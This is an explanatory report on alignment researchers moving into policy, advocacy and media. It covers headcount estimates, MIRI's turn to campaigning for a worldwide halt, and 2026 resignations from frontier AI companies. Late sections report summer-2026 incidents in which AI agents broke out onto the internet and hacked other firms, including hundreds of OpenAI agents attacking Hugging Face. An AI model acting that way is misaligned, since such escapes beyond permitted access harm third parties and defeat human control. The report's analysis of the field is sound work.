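# The movement of technical alignment researchers into advocacy, media and policy roles

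## Who moves out of alignment research, where they go and how many

Technical alignment research is scientific and engineering work on making AI systems pursue intended goals and detecting when they do not. Since about 2023, some alignment researchers have moved into drafting rules for governments, lobbying legislators, writing and speaking for the public, or examining AI companies from outside. Their colleagues disagree about whether these moves help or harm AI safety. They lack good figures on how many researchers have moved, because the available counts cover only how many people hold each type of job.

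Alignment research has several branches. Interpretability researchers try to work out a model's knowledge and goals from the numbers inside it. Evaluators test models for dangerous abilities or deception. Oversight and control researchers look for ways to supervise systems whose output people cannot easily check, and for monitors and restrictions that would limit the damage if a system's goals turned out to be wrong. A smaller group studies the mathematics of what an agent is and how agents interact. The mix at MATS, a research fellowship in Berkeley and London that trains newcomers, gives a rough idea of the proportions. In *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, MATS co-director Ryan Kidd said the mix was about 27% evaluations, 26% interpretability, 18% oversight and control, and 12% agency.

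*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (Stephen McAleese, 2025) has the fullest list of employers and estimates each one's staff in full-time equivalents (FTEs), where one FTE is one person working full time or two working half time. Among the frontier AI companies, which train the most capable models, it estimates that Anthropic has 40 FTEs on technical safety, Google DeepMind 30 and OpenAI 15. University groups together have roughly 130. The largest single entry is the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, with 50. Most of the remaining staff work at nonprofits and start-ups, including METR (31) and Apollo Research (19), outside evaluators that test companies' models or examine their safety practices.

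The company figures are probably too low. McAleese counted only full-time safety teams and inferred their size partly from published research. One reader put Google DeepMind's safety team alone at more than 40 people.

### The late turn to policy

Three of the 17 experts interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* between March 2023 and February 2024 recalled that most people in AI safety had long considered policy a dead end, and they counted this among the movement's mistakes. By their account, people in the field expected to solve the technical problem themselves and hoped that whoever built the first human-level AI would use the solution. One of the three, Jamie Bernardi, attributed this to mistrust of governments among the rationalists (the online community from which much of the field grew), little faith that people can solve coordination problems, and a dislike of consensus views. Holly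 Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, suspected motivated reasoning, with researchers wanting the answer to be the kind of work they already enjoyed.

Three out of 17 is a small number, but the interviewer did not raise every topic with every expert, so some of the others may have agreed without saying so. The sample also included no one from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest alignment research groups and a frequent target of the criticism. The interviewees did not agree on a remedy. Four wanted more people working to help governments govern AI, while three thought campaigning for a pause was a mistake.

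After 2022, AI drew more public attention, and researchers who wanted policy jobs had far more places to apply. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Bernardi credited it with the rush of interest among policymakers that followed. Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes in 2023, government bodies that test advanced models and advise on their risks, and the European AI Office followed in 2024. McAleese lists 45 organisations that do non-technical safety work, with 489 full-time-equivalent staff in total. Twenty of these organisations date from 2023 or later, and they account for 195 of those staff.

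Research organisations also shifted towards governance and policy. After its winter 2023–24 cohort, MATS planned changes that included support for AI governance mentors and a smaller share for interpretability. MIRI (2024) went further and put policy and public communication ahead of its research.

When MATS asked its alumni in 2024 about their career plans, one said they might move into governance because of a "huge lack of technical knowledge/experience in the field". Another was already working on AI policy in the US government and wanted to stay, mainly to gain experience.

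### Five kinds of move

Alignment researchers move into five kinds of work: government, lobbying or campaigning, media, technical governance or outside evaluation, and public speaking alongside a research job. Only lobbying and full-time media work reliably end a person's research. Some government posts end it and others do not, evaluation is mostly research, and people who speak publicly in their spare time are still researchers.

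Taking a government post does not by itself show that someone has left alignment research. Joseph Bloom, whom MATS lists among its alumni, went to the UK AI Security Institute and still does research there. He could become a public employee and remain a researcher because the institute runs its own technical teams. Someone who took a job drafting legislation in a ministry or advising a member of Congress would have to change occupation.

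Lobbying is the clearest case of leaving alignment research. Thomas Larsen took part in two MATS cohorts, in summer 2022 and winter 2023, and continued his research at MIRI before leaving to found the Center for AI Policy. The Center, which has since closed, pressed the US government for laws against catastrophic AI risks. MATS's *Thomas Larsen* profile describes this career path, and his colleagues called him a former AI safety researcher on the Center's *Thomas Larsen* page. His work there was advocacy in the strict sense, meant to persuade officials to adopt a particular policy, and did not involve experiments.

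Larsen then moved into media, in the broad sense of writing for a general audience. He joined the AI Futures Project and, as MATS records, co-wrote its widely read scenario *AI 2027*, which describes how AI might develop over the following years. His title there is researcher, and forecasting does take research, but it is not alignment research because it produces no method for making a system safe. Much of this kind of work involves explaining technical matters to decision-makers and voters, without necessarily urging a policy on them.

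Technical governance is technical work that supports rules. In The Cognitive Revolution interview, Kidd's examples were standards for evaluations, protocols for checking that companies comply, and working out how to make an off switch workable within a legal framework. Researchers who move into this work change their subject but keep most of their skills. Evaluating models at an outside organization is even closer to their earlier work. Marius Hobbhahn did independent alignment research, took part in MATS, and went on to found and lead Apollo Research, whose staff test frontier models for deception, among other things. Those tests produce papers that other alignment researchers use. McAleese counts Apollo and METR as technical organizations, so researchers who join either one are still in the field by that count.

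David Krueger is an example of the last kind, though an imperfect one. He is a machine learning professor with his own research group, which McAleese puts at 15 FTEs, but he also runs Evitable, an advocacy organisation. Running an organisation takes much more time than signing an open letter or occasionally talking to a journalist. When Krueger agreed to mentor MATS fellows in early 2026, part of the research he planned to discuss with them was about which messages and standards are actionable, so even his mentoring leaned towards advocacy.

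Many of the best-known people in this debate are borderline cases, meaning that their careers look like moves from alignment research into advocacy, but they either did no technical alignment research beforehand or still do it now. Elmore trained as an evolutionary biologist, so the field did not lose an alignment researcher when she began campaigning. Bloom and Hobbhahn did alignment research before and still do it. Resignations from frontier AI companies are especially confusing because they get news coverage whether or not the person changes occupation. Jan Leike publicly criticized OpenAI when he left in May 2024, but he continued doing alignment research at Anthropic. A resignation such as Jacob Coxon's from Anthropic in September 2026 does not by itself show whether the field has lost an alignment researcher.

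### How large the two sides are

McAleese estimated the size of the field in 2022 and again in September 2025. The second estimate still appears to be the latest count of the whole field. For 2026 there are impressions, such as Olson's remark in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (2026) that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight.

| | 2022 estimate (FTEs) | 2025 estimate (FTEs) | Yearly growth McAleese reports | Yearly growth implied by the two estimates |
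|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety | 300 | 600 | 21% | 26% |
| Non-technical AI safety | 100 | 500 | about 30% | 71% |

The last two columns differ, widely for the non-technical side, because of how McAleese calculated the growth rates. They come from curves fitted to the years 2010 to 2025, which assume that each organisation had its present staff from the year it was founded. Google DeepMind is therefore counted as having 30 safety researchers in 2010, which McAleese agreed is too many. The assumption inflates the early years and makes growth look slower than it was.

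Comparing the two estimates, by contrast, overstates growth, because the 2022 search missed organisations that the 2025 search found. The 25 non-technical organisations that existed before 2023 now have 294 FTEs, nearly three times the 100 that McAleese counted for the whole sector in 2022. These organisations may have grown, but some of the fivefold increase must come from better searching. The 30% figure is also weak because McAleese found that a straight line fitted the non-technical data well, and a straight line has no constant percentage growth rate. The policy side has grown faster than the technical side by either measure, but it is unclear from these data how much faster.

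The headcounts are uncertain too. McAleese looked at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published output, then made what he called an intuitive guess for each organisation. A member of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley later put its technical staff at about 18, where the table has 10. The table lists 25 non-technical FTEs at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, but a staff member there thought that perhaps a quarter of the centre's work concerned the governance of very advanced AI. Another reader noticed that each revision had raised the technical figures for past years, and calculated that if the pattern held, the present count was 50 to 100% too low. McAleese attributed the pattern partly to the new way of modelling early years and partly to the longer list of organisations. These corrections suggest that the table undercounts technical staff and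 overcounts non-technical staff, in which case the gap between the two is wider than the estimates of 600 and 500 imply.

"Non-technical" also covers much more than advocacy. It includes academic centres, forecasters, the staff of a grantmaking foundation and 50 officials at the European AI Office. McAleese labels only 79 of the 489 itemised FTEs as advocacy, and most of the rest are policy researchers and governance staff.

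Several organisations have both technical and non-technical entries in the tables. The UK AI Security Institute has 50 technical and 25 governance FTEs, and OpenAI has 15 and 10. Only MIRI's entries show a change of direction. Its technical entry, with 10 FTEs, ends in 2024, and an advocacy entry with 5 FTEs begins the same year. The tables do not show whether the same people changed their work or whether MIRI let researchers go and hired communicators.

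### What MATS knows about its alumni

A training programme's records of its former fellows should be a better source, because all of them once did alignment research or at least trained for it. MATS, the largest such programme on the technical side, has published results from two alumni surveys, but neither set of results includes the share who work in governance or government.

In early to mid 2024, MATS sent its first survey to people from its first four programmes, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023. It received 72 answers, a response rate of 46%. Of the respondents, 49% had jobs or internships in alignment or control and 29% did alignment research independently, for a total of 78% in alignment research. One person (1.4%) worked on making AI more capable. The other respondents, about a fifth of the total or some 15 people, were working in policy, doing unrelated academic work,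 founding companies or looking for a job. At most about a fifth of respondents had therefore left alignment research for policy at the time of the survey, and the true share was probably well below that. This upper limit does not cover the more than half of alumni who did not reply, and people who have left the field may be less likely to respond.

MATS knew the survey was incomplete on this point. When a reader asked how many alumni worked at AI companies in any role, MATS staff said they were separately researching where each alumnus had ended up.

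The second survey, from the third quarter of 2025, had 123 respondents, of whom MATS analysed 106. Participation was voluntary, and MATS warns that the sample leans heavily towards engaged and successful alumni. The questionnaire recorded government as a type of employer, but the published table has columns only for AI safety organisations and frontier AI companies. Those columns are hard to interpret. For the most recent cohort, they show 94% at a safety organisation and 100% at a frontier company, so the categories must overlap or the coding must be loose.

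MATS's headline figure is more recent and covers more people. In its call for applications for summer 2026, MATS reported 446 fellows to date, with about 80% of alumni working directly in AI safety or security. This figure is nearly useless for determining who leaves research. An earlier MATS call names some of the employers included, among them Anthropic, OpenAI, the UK AI Security Institute and RAND, a policy research organisation. An interpretability researcher who takes a policy job at RAND counts toward the 80%, just like one who stays in interpretability.

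MATS is also an unlikely place to find future lobbyists. Kidd said in The Cognitive Revolution interview that MATS keeps advocacy to a minimum because US law limits what charities can do and it wants to stay politically neutral. Governance made up about 10% of the programme in January 2026, and its share had been roughly the same for two years. People set on a policy career can choose other fellowships, including those run by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and Horizon, which places fellows in US policy posts.

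Well over 10% of MATS applicants are interested in policy or governance work. About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 cohort, and about 445 of them chose the Policy & Strategy track, according to *Does the policy/governance rubric work?*, MATS's analysis of its own selection process. The analysis gives two figures for the Technical Governance track, about 250 in the introduction and 373 in the statistics. Applicants could pick several tracks, so adding the totals for the two tracks would count some people twice. MATS puts the combined pool at 584 people. If the 373 figure is right, 234 people chose both tracks (445 + 373 − 584).

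About 27% of applicants showed an interest in at least one of the two tracks. Ticking a box takes little effort, and many may have ticked the empirical research box too. The applicants are also at the start of their careers in the field, and someone who applies to study policy in 2026 without having done alignment research has not moved out of it.

### Why these figures do not measure the flow

Every number so far counts people who held or wanted posts at a given date. These totals don't show how many people moved between technical and non-technical work over a given period. The non-technical side gained 400 FTEs between McAleese's two estimates, but alignment researchers could have filled many of those posts or hardly any. The technical side doubled in the same period, which shows only that more people joined than left.

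Technical researchers moving into policy can explain only part of the growth in non-technical roles. McAleese counted 300 technical FTEs in 2022. Even if all of them had gone into policy by 2025, a quarter of the non-technical growth would have had to come from elsewhere. Nowhere near that many moved, since most of the established research groups still exist and have kept their staff. Newcomers and people from law, the civil service, academia and other campaigns must therefore account for a large part of the increase, and probably most of it.

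Applications to MATS were growing by 70% a year, as Kidd (2025) reported in *Ryan Kidd's Quick takes*, and applications to BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses on AI safety, were multiplying by 4.7 a year. In 2022 McAleese found 45 researchers on Google Scholar who listed AI governance as a field, and by 2025 there were more than 300. Some may be former alignment researchers, but scholars of law or international relations can also list the field.

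The closest thing to data on actual movement is *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, in which Christopher Clay traced 647 alumni of nine fellowships. About a fifth had done more than one fellowship, and they mostly stayed within the same field. On the technical side, 13 people did both MATS and the research programme SPAR, and nine did both MATS and AI Safety Camp. On the governance side, 13 did both GovAI and ERA, and nine did both GovAI and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. MATS and GovAI are the largest programmes in the dataset, with 218 and 118 alumni, yet they are not among the ten most common pairings, the smallest of which has four people. Few people seem to cross between technical and governance work at the training stage.

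Clay could include only alumni who mention their fellowship on LinkedIn. He calls his results on later employment directional because he used AI tools to extract them and judged by eye who works in AI safety. More importantly, a researcher with five years' experience has no reason to enrol in a second fellowship before taking a government post, so the dataset would miss that move. The dispute is mostly about such researchers.

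Measuring the flow would require tracking individual researchers over time. The starting list could name everyone who did technical alignment research in, say, 2022, drawn from paper bylines and staff pages. For each later year, it would record each person's employer, main task, and share of working time still spent on research. The task matters because an employee of the UK AI Security Institute could be an experimenter or a policy adviser, and the share of time matters because Krueger would otherwise count as either fully in or fully out of research. A second list, of people now in policy and advocacy posts and the job each held before, would show how many came from alignment research. Both lists would have to cover several years, since some people return to research.

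Some of the data needed to measure these moves may already exist. Clay has offered to share his dataset with other researchers on request, and its employment histories would let them separate former technical fellows who now work in policy from those who started in policy. MATS said in 2024 that it would publish where each of its alumni works. If it sorted those jobs by task, the data would give a departure rate for several hundred people who trained as researchers, but not for the senior researchers who trained them.

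## The view that policy and public communication should come before alignment research

For about two decades MIRI mainly did technical research on how to build smarter-than-human AI without catastrophe, and the results disappointed its leaders. In December 2020 Nate Soares, who then ran the organisation, wrote that the research programme it had begun in 2017 had largely failed. MIRI spent the next two years looking for something better. Its 2024 strategy update put policy and communication first. Harlan Stewart, of its communications team, explained in that April's newsletter that MIRI had grown more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time, and somewhat more hopeful that governments would agree to stop frontier AI development for a very long time.

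### The argument from too little time

MIRI's case has four steps:

1. Researchers are unlikely to solve alignment before someone builds AI that is smarter than humans, and such an AI, if unaligned, would probably kill everyone.
2. Governments could stop or slow the development of such AI.
3. Alignment research can therefore pay off only if policy buys it more time.
4. So people and money should move from research to policy and public communication.

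MIRI's researchers expect artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks) soon. When MIRI polled most of them in autumn 2023, the median estimate was nine years. Two years later, *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), MIRI's long statement of its case, did not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two. It argues that there is no reason for progress to stop at the human level, and cites Go programs, which went in about a year from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest. It also predicts that superhuman AI will pursue goals, and that those goals will be the wrong ones. MIRI judged that the whole field, itself included, had made little progress compared with what the problem requires, and that most researchers were working on side issues or assuming the central difficulty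 away.

MIRI had long considered an enforceable international agreement so hard to reach that a technical solution looked more likely. The public reaction in 2023 changed its mind. Early that year Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, called in TIME magazine for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, and Stewart reports that the article was the site's most viewed page for a week. In December Senator Chuck Schumer opened a forum on AI risk by asking the guests, including MIRI's chief executive Malo Bourgon, for their probability of doomsday. MIRI still thought policy efforts very unlikely to succeed, but it chose them because every other plan it knew of looked worse.

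Soares and Yudkowsky do not think people should attempt alignment at humanity's present level of intelligence, even during a long halt. They propose that scientists first find ways to raise human intelligence, for instance by running copies of human minds on computers, and that the smarter people who result then work on alignment. Others at MIRI have varying degrees of hope in this plan.

Whether a researcher does more good in advocacy depends largely on how much she could raise the chance of a long halt, compared with the chance of solving alignment without one. Let q be the chance that policy work secures a long halt, r the chance that people solve alignment if there is a halt, and p the chance that they solve it in time without one. The chance of a good outcome is then (1 − q)p + qr. Raising q by one percentage point increases that chance by r − p of a point, and raising p by one point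 increases it by 1 − q of a point. With invented values of 5% for p, 10% for q and 60% for r, an extra point of q adds 0.55 of a point and an extra point of p adds 0.9. At these values, a researcher does more good in advocacy only if she can raise the chance of a halt by more than about 1.6 points for every point her research would have added to p.

MIRI's conclusion therefore depends on the claim that more research would hardly improve the odds of solving alignment in time. Low odds alone are not enough, because if more research could improve them, that would be a reason to do more of it. MIRI's evidence is partly its own failure. This is weak evidence, since most alignment researchers now run experiments on working models that did not exist when MIRI chose its research directions. The rest is MIRI's judgement that those experiments miss the main problem.

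Researchers can also move into policy without accepting any of this. A researcher may believe that interpretability is going well and still take a government job because she explains things clearly, knows the right officials or was only an average experimenter. Her decision rests on her own strengths, so her colleagues have no reason to follow her. The MATS alumnus who was considering governance because the field lacks technical knowledge reasoned this way. If more research would hardly help, however, researchers have reason to move regardless of how good they are at research.

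Not all MIRI staff accepted the general claim. In a footnote to the strategy update, one of them supported a short-term push for regulation but argued that research remained MIRI's comparative advantage in the medium to long term. They wanted more of the research to support safety standards, and thought that persuading government scientists and decision-makers at AI companies would achieve more than making philosophical arguments to the public.

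### MIRI's campaign for a halt

In May 2024, MIRI published a communications plan aimed at convincing the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide (MIRI, 2024). MIRI expected the usual political bargaining to turn any bill into an ineffective compromise, and thought legislators would pass strong enough laws only if they understood that unaligned AI would kill everyone, including their children. In the meantime, it asked governments and companies to prepare an "off switch", the legal and technical means to halt dangerous AI work if they later decide to.

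MIRI's main audience was policymakers and their staff. It also wanted to reach their advisers, especially those with national security experience, and the general public, whose demands elected politicians have reason to meet. It also kept talking to technical people, because it thought only they could hold its arguments to a high standard. Several people had advised MIRI to be more diplomatic and save its credibility. It declined, partly because many other organisations already took the pragmatic approach and partly because it thought a milder message would never motivate measures this drastic. It left protests to other groups. It also looked for a spokesperson other than Yudkowsky, whose time and energy were already a bottleneck.

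McAleese's table does not show whether MIRI's researchers changed jobs or were replaced by communicators, but both happened. Yudkowsky and Soares became MIRI's main public voices, and Peter Barnett, co-author of a technical report on why training powerful AI leads to misalignment by default, became one of the first two members of a new Technical Governance Team. Other researchers left, including the agent foundations group, whose departure MIRI announced in *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (2024). MIRI (2025) reported that by December 2025 its communications team had about seven full-time staff, including Yudkowsky and Soares, and that the organization still supported a small amount of alignment research.

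The Technical Governance Team works out how a halt could operate. In August 2025 its researcher Aaron Scher described an international body that would monitor AI development, ban large training runs and restrict some research (*What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, 2025). A tentative draft treaty followed in September. The fuller November version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), proposes halting dangerous advances while letting people keep today's AI. Inspections would naturally focus on advanced chips, because developers cannot train frontier models without them. MIRI's *Summary: AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2026) adds limits on publishing algorithms that would make superintelligence much cheaper to build, and efforts to steer key researchers into safer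 work. Scher acknowledged that inspectors would have trouble telling benign AI work from dangerous work.

The team also advises governments. It took part in the working groups that drafted the European Union's code of practice for AI companies, and Scher spoke about verification to the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers. Bourgon testified to a committee of the Canadian House of Commons in November 2025.

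MIRI's largest communications project was the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published on 16 September 2025. In it, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. The book reached seventh place on the New York Times nonfiction list, and interviews with them drew millions of views. MIRI spent far more on producing and promoting the book than it earned, and expected no net income from it.

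By MIRI's own account, journalists were polarised, with some calling the book a must-read and others dismissing it. Its endorsers were unusually varied and included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, the actor Whoopi Goldberg and the political strategist Steve Bannon. The legal and security publication Lawfare ran a review by Jakub Kraus, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025). Critics who follow the field closely wrote long replies. The reading list for 80,000 Hours' video about the book, *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*, includes replies by the philosophers Will MacAskill and Joe Carlsmith, as well as *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* by Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu.

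Representative Brad Sherman held up the book in Congress in January 2026 (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*). MIRI also wrote in a fundraising appeal that members of Congress had told it the book influenced their thinking. MIRI had an interest in sounding successful there, but it added that it was too early to assess the book's impact with confidence.

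The appeal, MIRI's first in six years, raised $3.4 million against a target of $6 million. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, later gave $10 million and an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), and MIRI's reserves roughly tripled. MIRI had budgeted about $8 million for 2026, including $3.2 million for outreach and $2.3 million for research, a category that now includes most of its governance work. Its planned hires included someone to measure which arguments and formats persuade people.

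In the autumn of 2026 MIRI was running a news and analysis channel called AI StopWatch and had compiled a memo of Chinese statements in favour of international AI governance. In November it launched an advertising campaign with the agency Don't Panic. The campaign's website, *Do not accept*, imitates the terms and conditions that people click through online. In the first item, visitors accept that the companies' AIs are already escaping their control. Cinema showings of the campaign's film and outdoor advertising in New York are to follow, according to rcc (2026) in *rcc's Shortform* on the LessWrong forum. rcc doubted that the film would persuade newcomers, because it does not define superintelligence or explain why superintelligence would be dangerous. MIRI's 2024 plan had depended on people understanding the argument. The website gives reasons and sources, but viewers have to look for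 them.

### Pessimism and current technical work

Critics have noticed that the people who are most pessimistic about alignment seldom seem to engage with recent technical research. MIRI is open to this criticism because it began scaling back its research in late 2020, two years before ChatGPT. In a post dated April Fool's Day 2022, which Kraus quotes, Yudkowsky wrote that "humanity isn't going to solve the alignment problem, or even try very hard". One reader of the strategy update thought MIRI relied too heavily on its own framing of the problem and had wrongly concluded that further work was doomed. This reader expected faster progress if more people approached alignment from unrelated starting points.

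Technical optimists add that neural networks are easier to correct than people. Researchers can read and change every number inside a network, which nobody can do with a brain, and training adjusts all those numbers at once towards the desired behaviour. They argue that training would tend to remove a hidden plan that did nothing to improve a model's score. MIRI answers that success with present models is weak evidence about systems much smarter than their supervisors, because people might be unable to correct such a system after its first serious failure. Reading more papers about current models would not settle this disagreement, though it might change how likely each side finds the other's view.

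Some people who have stayed close to the research are also alarmed. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, now sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Geoffrey Irving (2026), who has done safety research at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%.

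These estimates support MIRI's alarm more than its conclusion about research. If the odds of survival are about even, a good deal of research could still improve them. Soares's own forecast sounds similar, since he puts the odds that humanity has less than ten years left at better than even, as Gioino (2026) reported in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*. But that forecast allows for the possibility that governments step in or progress slows. In his book, he gives humanity almost no chance of surviving a superintelligence built with current methods, and only that much bleaker estimate makes further alignment research look pointless.

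### Alignment research during a pause

Alignment researchers learn by trying a method on a model, seeing where it fails and correcting it. In 2023 opponents of a pause argued that it would break this cycle, since researchers would have to keep testing their ideas on GPT-4, which the opponents thought OpenAI could already align fairly well. They pointed to the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when researchers had no general-purpose model to study and produced theory, philosophical argument and toy experiments. MIRI, which was prominent in that work, later admitted that its efforts had largely failed.

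The same critics worried that lifting a pause all at once would let developers train far more capable models almost immediately, leaving alignment researchers very little time to find and fix new problems. Chips would keep improving while work on the software was paused. If computing power per dollar doubled every two and a half years, as it did between 2006 and 2021, the same money would buy 16 times as much computing power after ten years and 256 times as much after twenty.

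The comparison with the years before 2020 is weaker now than it was in 2023. Researchers would enter a pause with models far more capable than GPT-4, including agents that broke out onto the internet and hacked other companies in the summer of 2026. They would have plenty of misbehaviour to study, and the agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted would let them keep using existing models. MIRI would also restrict the use of advanced chips, which would limit how much computing power built up during the pause, although chip designs could still improve. Some readers complained that the draft has no plan for ending the pause. Its defenders replied that the governing body it creates could change the rules, and so relax them gradually.

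A harder problem is that some dangers may appear only in more capable models, which nobody can study while a halt prevents anyone from building them. MIRI considers this a reason for the halt, because it expects those models to be lethal. Which side is right depends largely on how suddenly AI becomes dangerous. Researchers can learn from failures that people survive if each generation is only a little more capable than the last, but after a large jump, the first failure could kill everyone. A treaty body that restricted dangerous research would also have to decide case by case which alignment experiments to allow, because alignment research can make models more useful as well as better behaved, as training on human feedback did.

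Someone also has to do the research that a pause makes time for. When MIRI parted with its agent foundations researchers, one reader of the newsletter asked why an organisation that wanted a pause would stop sponsoring research on the problems people are meant to solve during it. The reader pointed out that even if people with enhanced intelligence eventually take over the research, they would want as much earlier work as possible to build on. In the arithmetic above, a halt is worth r − p, and r falls if researchers have left the field by the time the halt begins. Even someone who shares MIRI's pessimism about the present race therefore has a reason to keep some researchers working on alignment.

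### The odds of a worldwide halt

Each country would gain money and military power by staying out of an agreement to pause AI development, or by cheating on it. Opponents of a pause think this temptation is far greater than the one governments resisted when they banned chemical weapons, and they doubt that every government will come to share the pessimists' view of alignment. If only a few countries paused, development might move to places with looser safety rules, so a successful national campaign could make the danger worse. Some opponents also fear that an authority strong enough to enforce a worldwide ban could become a permanent tyranny.

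MIRI concedes that a global treaty is unlikely but argues that its other options are worse. That argument works only for people who already share its view of alignment research, because anyone who gives the research a fair chance of success has a better option than pursuing an unlikely treaty.

MIRI also thinks open discussion can improve the odds of a halt. In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that various officials in Washington share their concerns but cannot solve the problem until far more officials, in the United States and abroad, get involved. If so, advocates who avoid mentioning a halt because it seems unrealistic make it harder for those officials to find one another.

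Political support grew in 2026. MIRI noted that, after Jacob Coxon's resignation and a series of incidents with rogue AI agents, chief executives of AI companies and more than a thousand employees called for a potential slowdown of the industry. In September, world leaders at the United Nations called for pacing and international coordination. In *Statement*, Anthony Aguirre (2026) welcomed those calls on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, but wanted practical solutions to follow.

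Pacing means controlling the speed of development, and a government can support it without ever agreeing to stop. This matters more to MIRI than to most advocates because MIRI holds that only a worldwide shutdown will prevent extinction. By that standard, a campaign that won only a modest slowdown would have achieved little. The off switch is a less all-or-nothing aim, because governments could track advanced chips and give themselves the legal power to halt training runs well before they agreed to use it. Those preparations would still be in place if a disaster changed their minds.

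## The view that safety researchers should leave AI companies

A researcher can reject MIRI's pessimism about alignment research and still decide that a frontier AI company is the wrong place to do it. Jan Leike co-led OpenAI's team for controlling future superhuman systems before moving to Anthropic in 2024. When he left OpenAI, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", as Fortune (2024) reported. At least eight other researchers, including co-founder John Schulman, left OpenAI in the months around his departure. Leike's complaint was about OpenAI, but the people who resigned in 2026, or urged others to resign, mostly blamed the race between the companies, and several included Anthropic in that criticism.

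### What the people who left had worked on

Joe Benton, Jacob Coxon and David Robinson each published their reasons for leaving between early September and early October 2026. Only Benton had been doing alignment research. He left Anthropic's safety team at the end of August and wrote in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) that he would soon join the outside evaluator METR. METR's work is technical, so the move changed his employer and his subject more than his occupation.

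Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He had decided to leave the industry altogether, according to BNN Bloomberg's *'They're playing with our lives'* (2026). He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict enormous amounts of text. Pretraining research makes models more capable, so alignment research lost nobody when he left, and if his departure directly slowed anything, it was the work he considers dangerous.

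Robinson led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team. He oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches in three and a half years, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), and led the drafting of the company's current Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities. He is neither a programmer nor a data scientist. Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* describes his role as a conduit between the teams that build the models and the interested public. Since resigning he has moved into advocacy, calling for governments to regulate advanced AI much as they regulate nuclear power or aviation.

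Yoshua Bengio, who did not work at an AI company himself, made the broadest appeal for researchers to leave. He is a professor whose work on deep learning helped make today's models possible, and he turned to AI safety only after ChatGPT appeared. In an open letter of 8 October 2026, Bengio (2026) told company researchers who truly prioritise safety that it was time to leave. He invited them to continue doing technical research at LawZero, the non-profit he founded in Montreal in 2025 to build AI that is safe by design and will not scheme against its users.

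None of these cases shows an alignment researcher giving up research. A company may still lose something important when a safety researcher leaves, such as a person who knows its systems and can object to a launch. That loss affects the company's safety but not necessarily the field's research capacity.

### Benton's argument from political will

Benton gave the fullest argument that leaving has better effects than staying. He wants society to consider managing how fast AI improves, and thinks that even holding progress at its present rate could be a success, since the companies are trying to move much faster. This aim, known as pacing, is more modest than the worldwide halt MIRI advocates.

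Pacing would need political will, legal protection and a technical way to check what companies do. Benton is optimistic about the technical part. Competing companies that agreed to restrain themselves could be sued under antitrust rules. Benton worries most about political will. At present an AI company could lose control of its systems, or set off a runaway process in which AI improves AI, without the public finding out. He doubts that voters and politicians will demand restraint while only employees can see how far the technology has advanced. He expects independent assessments to help with this, and also to change companies' incentives so that they can address the risks.

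The events of the summer gave the argument some support, since pressure for restraint grew once people outside the companies could see what had gone wrong. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their agents' break-outs and hacks about a week apart. In the worst case, hundreds of OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Both companies paused some evaluations. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*).

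But the public learned of those incidents because the companies announced them, and evaluators usually see only what a company lets them see. METR did publish an investigation of the Hugging Face attack in August, so outsiders can get a close look after a failure, but getting one beforehand is harder. Benton seems aware of this, because he ends by asking the public to demand disclosure of how fast capabilities are growing, stricter reporting of incidents and near-misses, minimum standards for companies' safety frameworks, and independent checks that the companies meet them. Without such requirements, his plan depends on the cooperation of the companies it is supposed to hold to account.

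### Conscience, freedom to speak and distrust

Coxon's reasons were more moral than strategic. In a post reprinted in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026), he wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is acting responsibly. By his account, many people at OpenAI have not grasped what is at stake, while people at Anthropic have but believe they must develop the technology first because nobody else will act responsibly. Coxon called this a "hubristic gamble" and thought no private company should be starting it.

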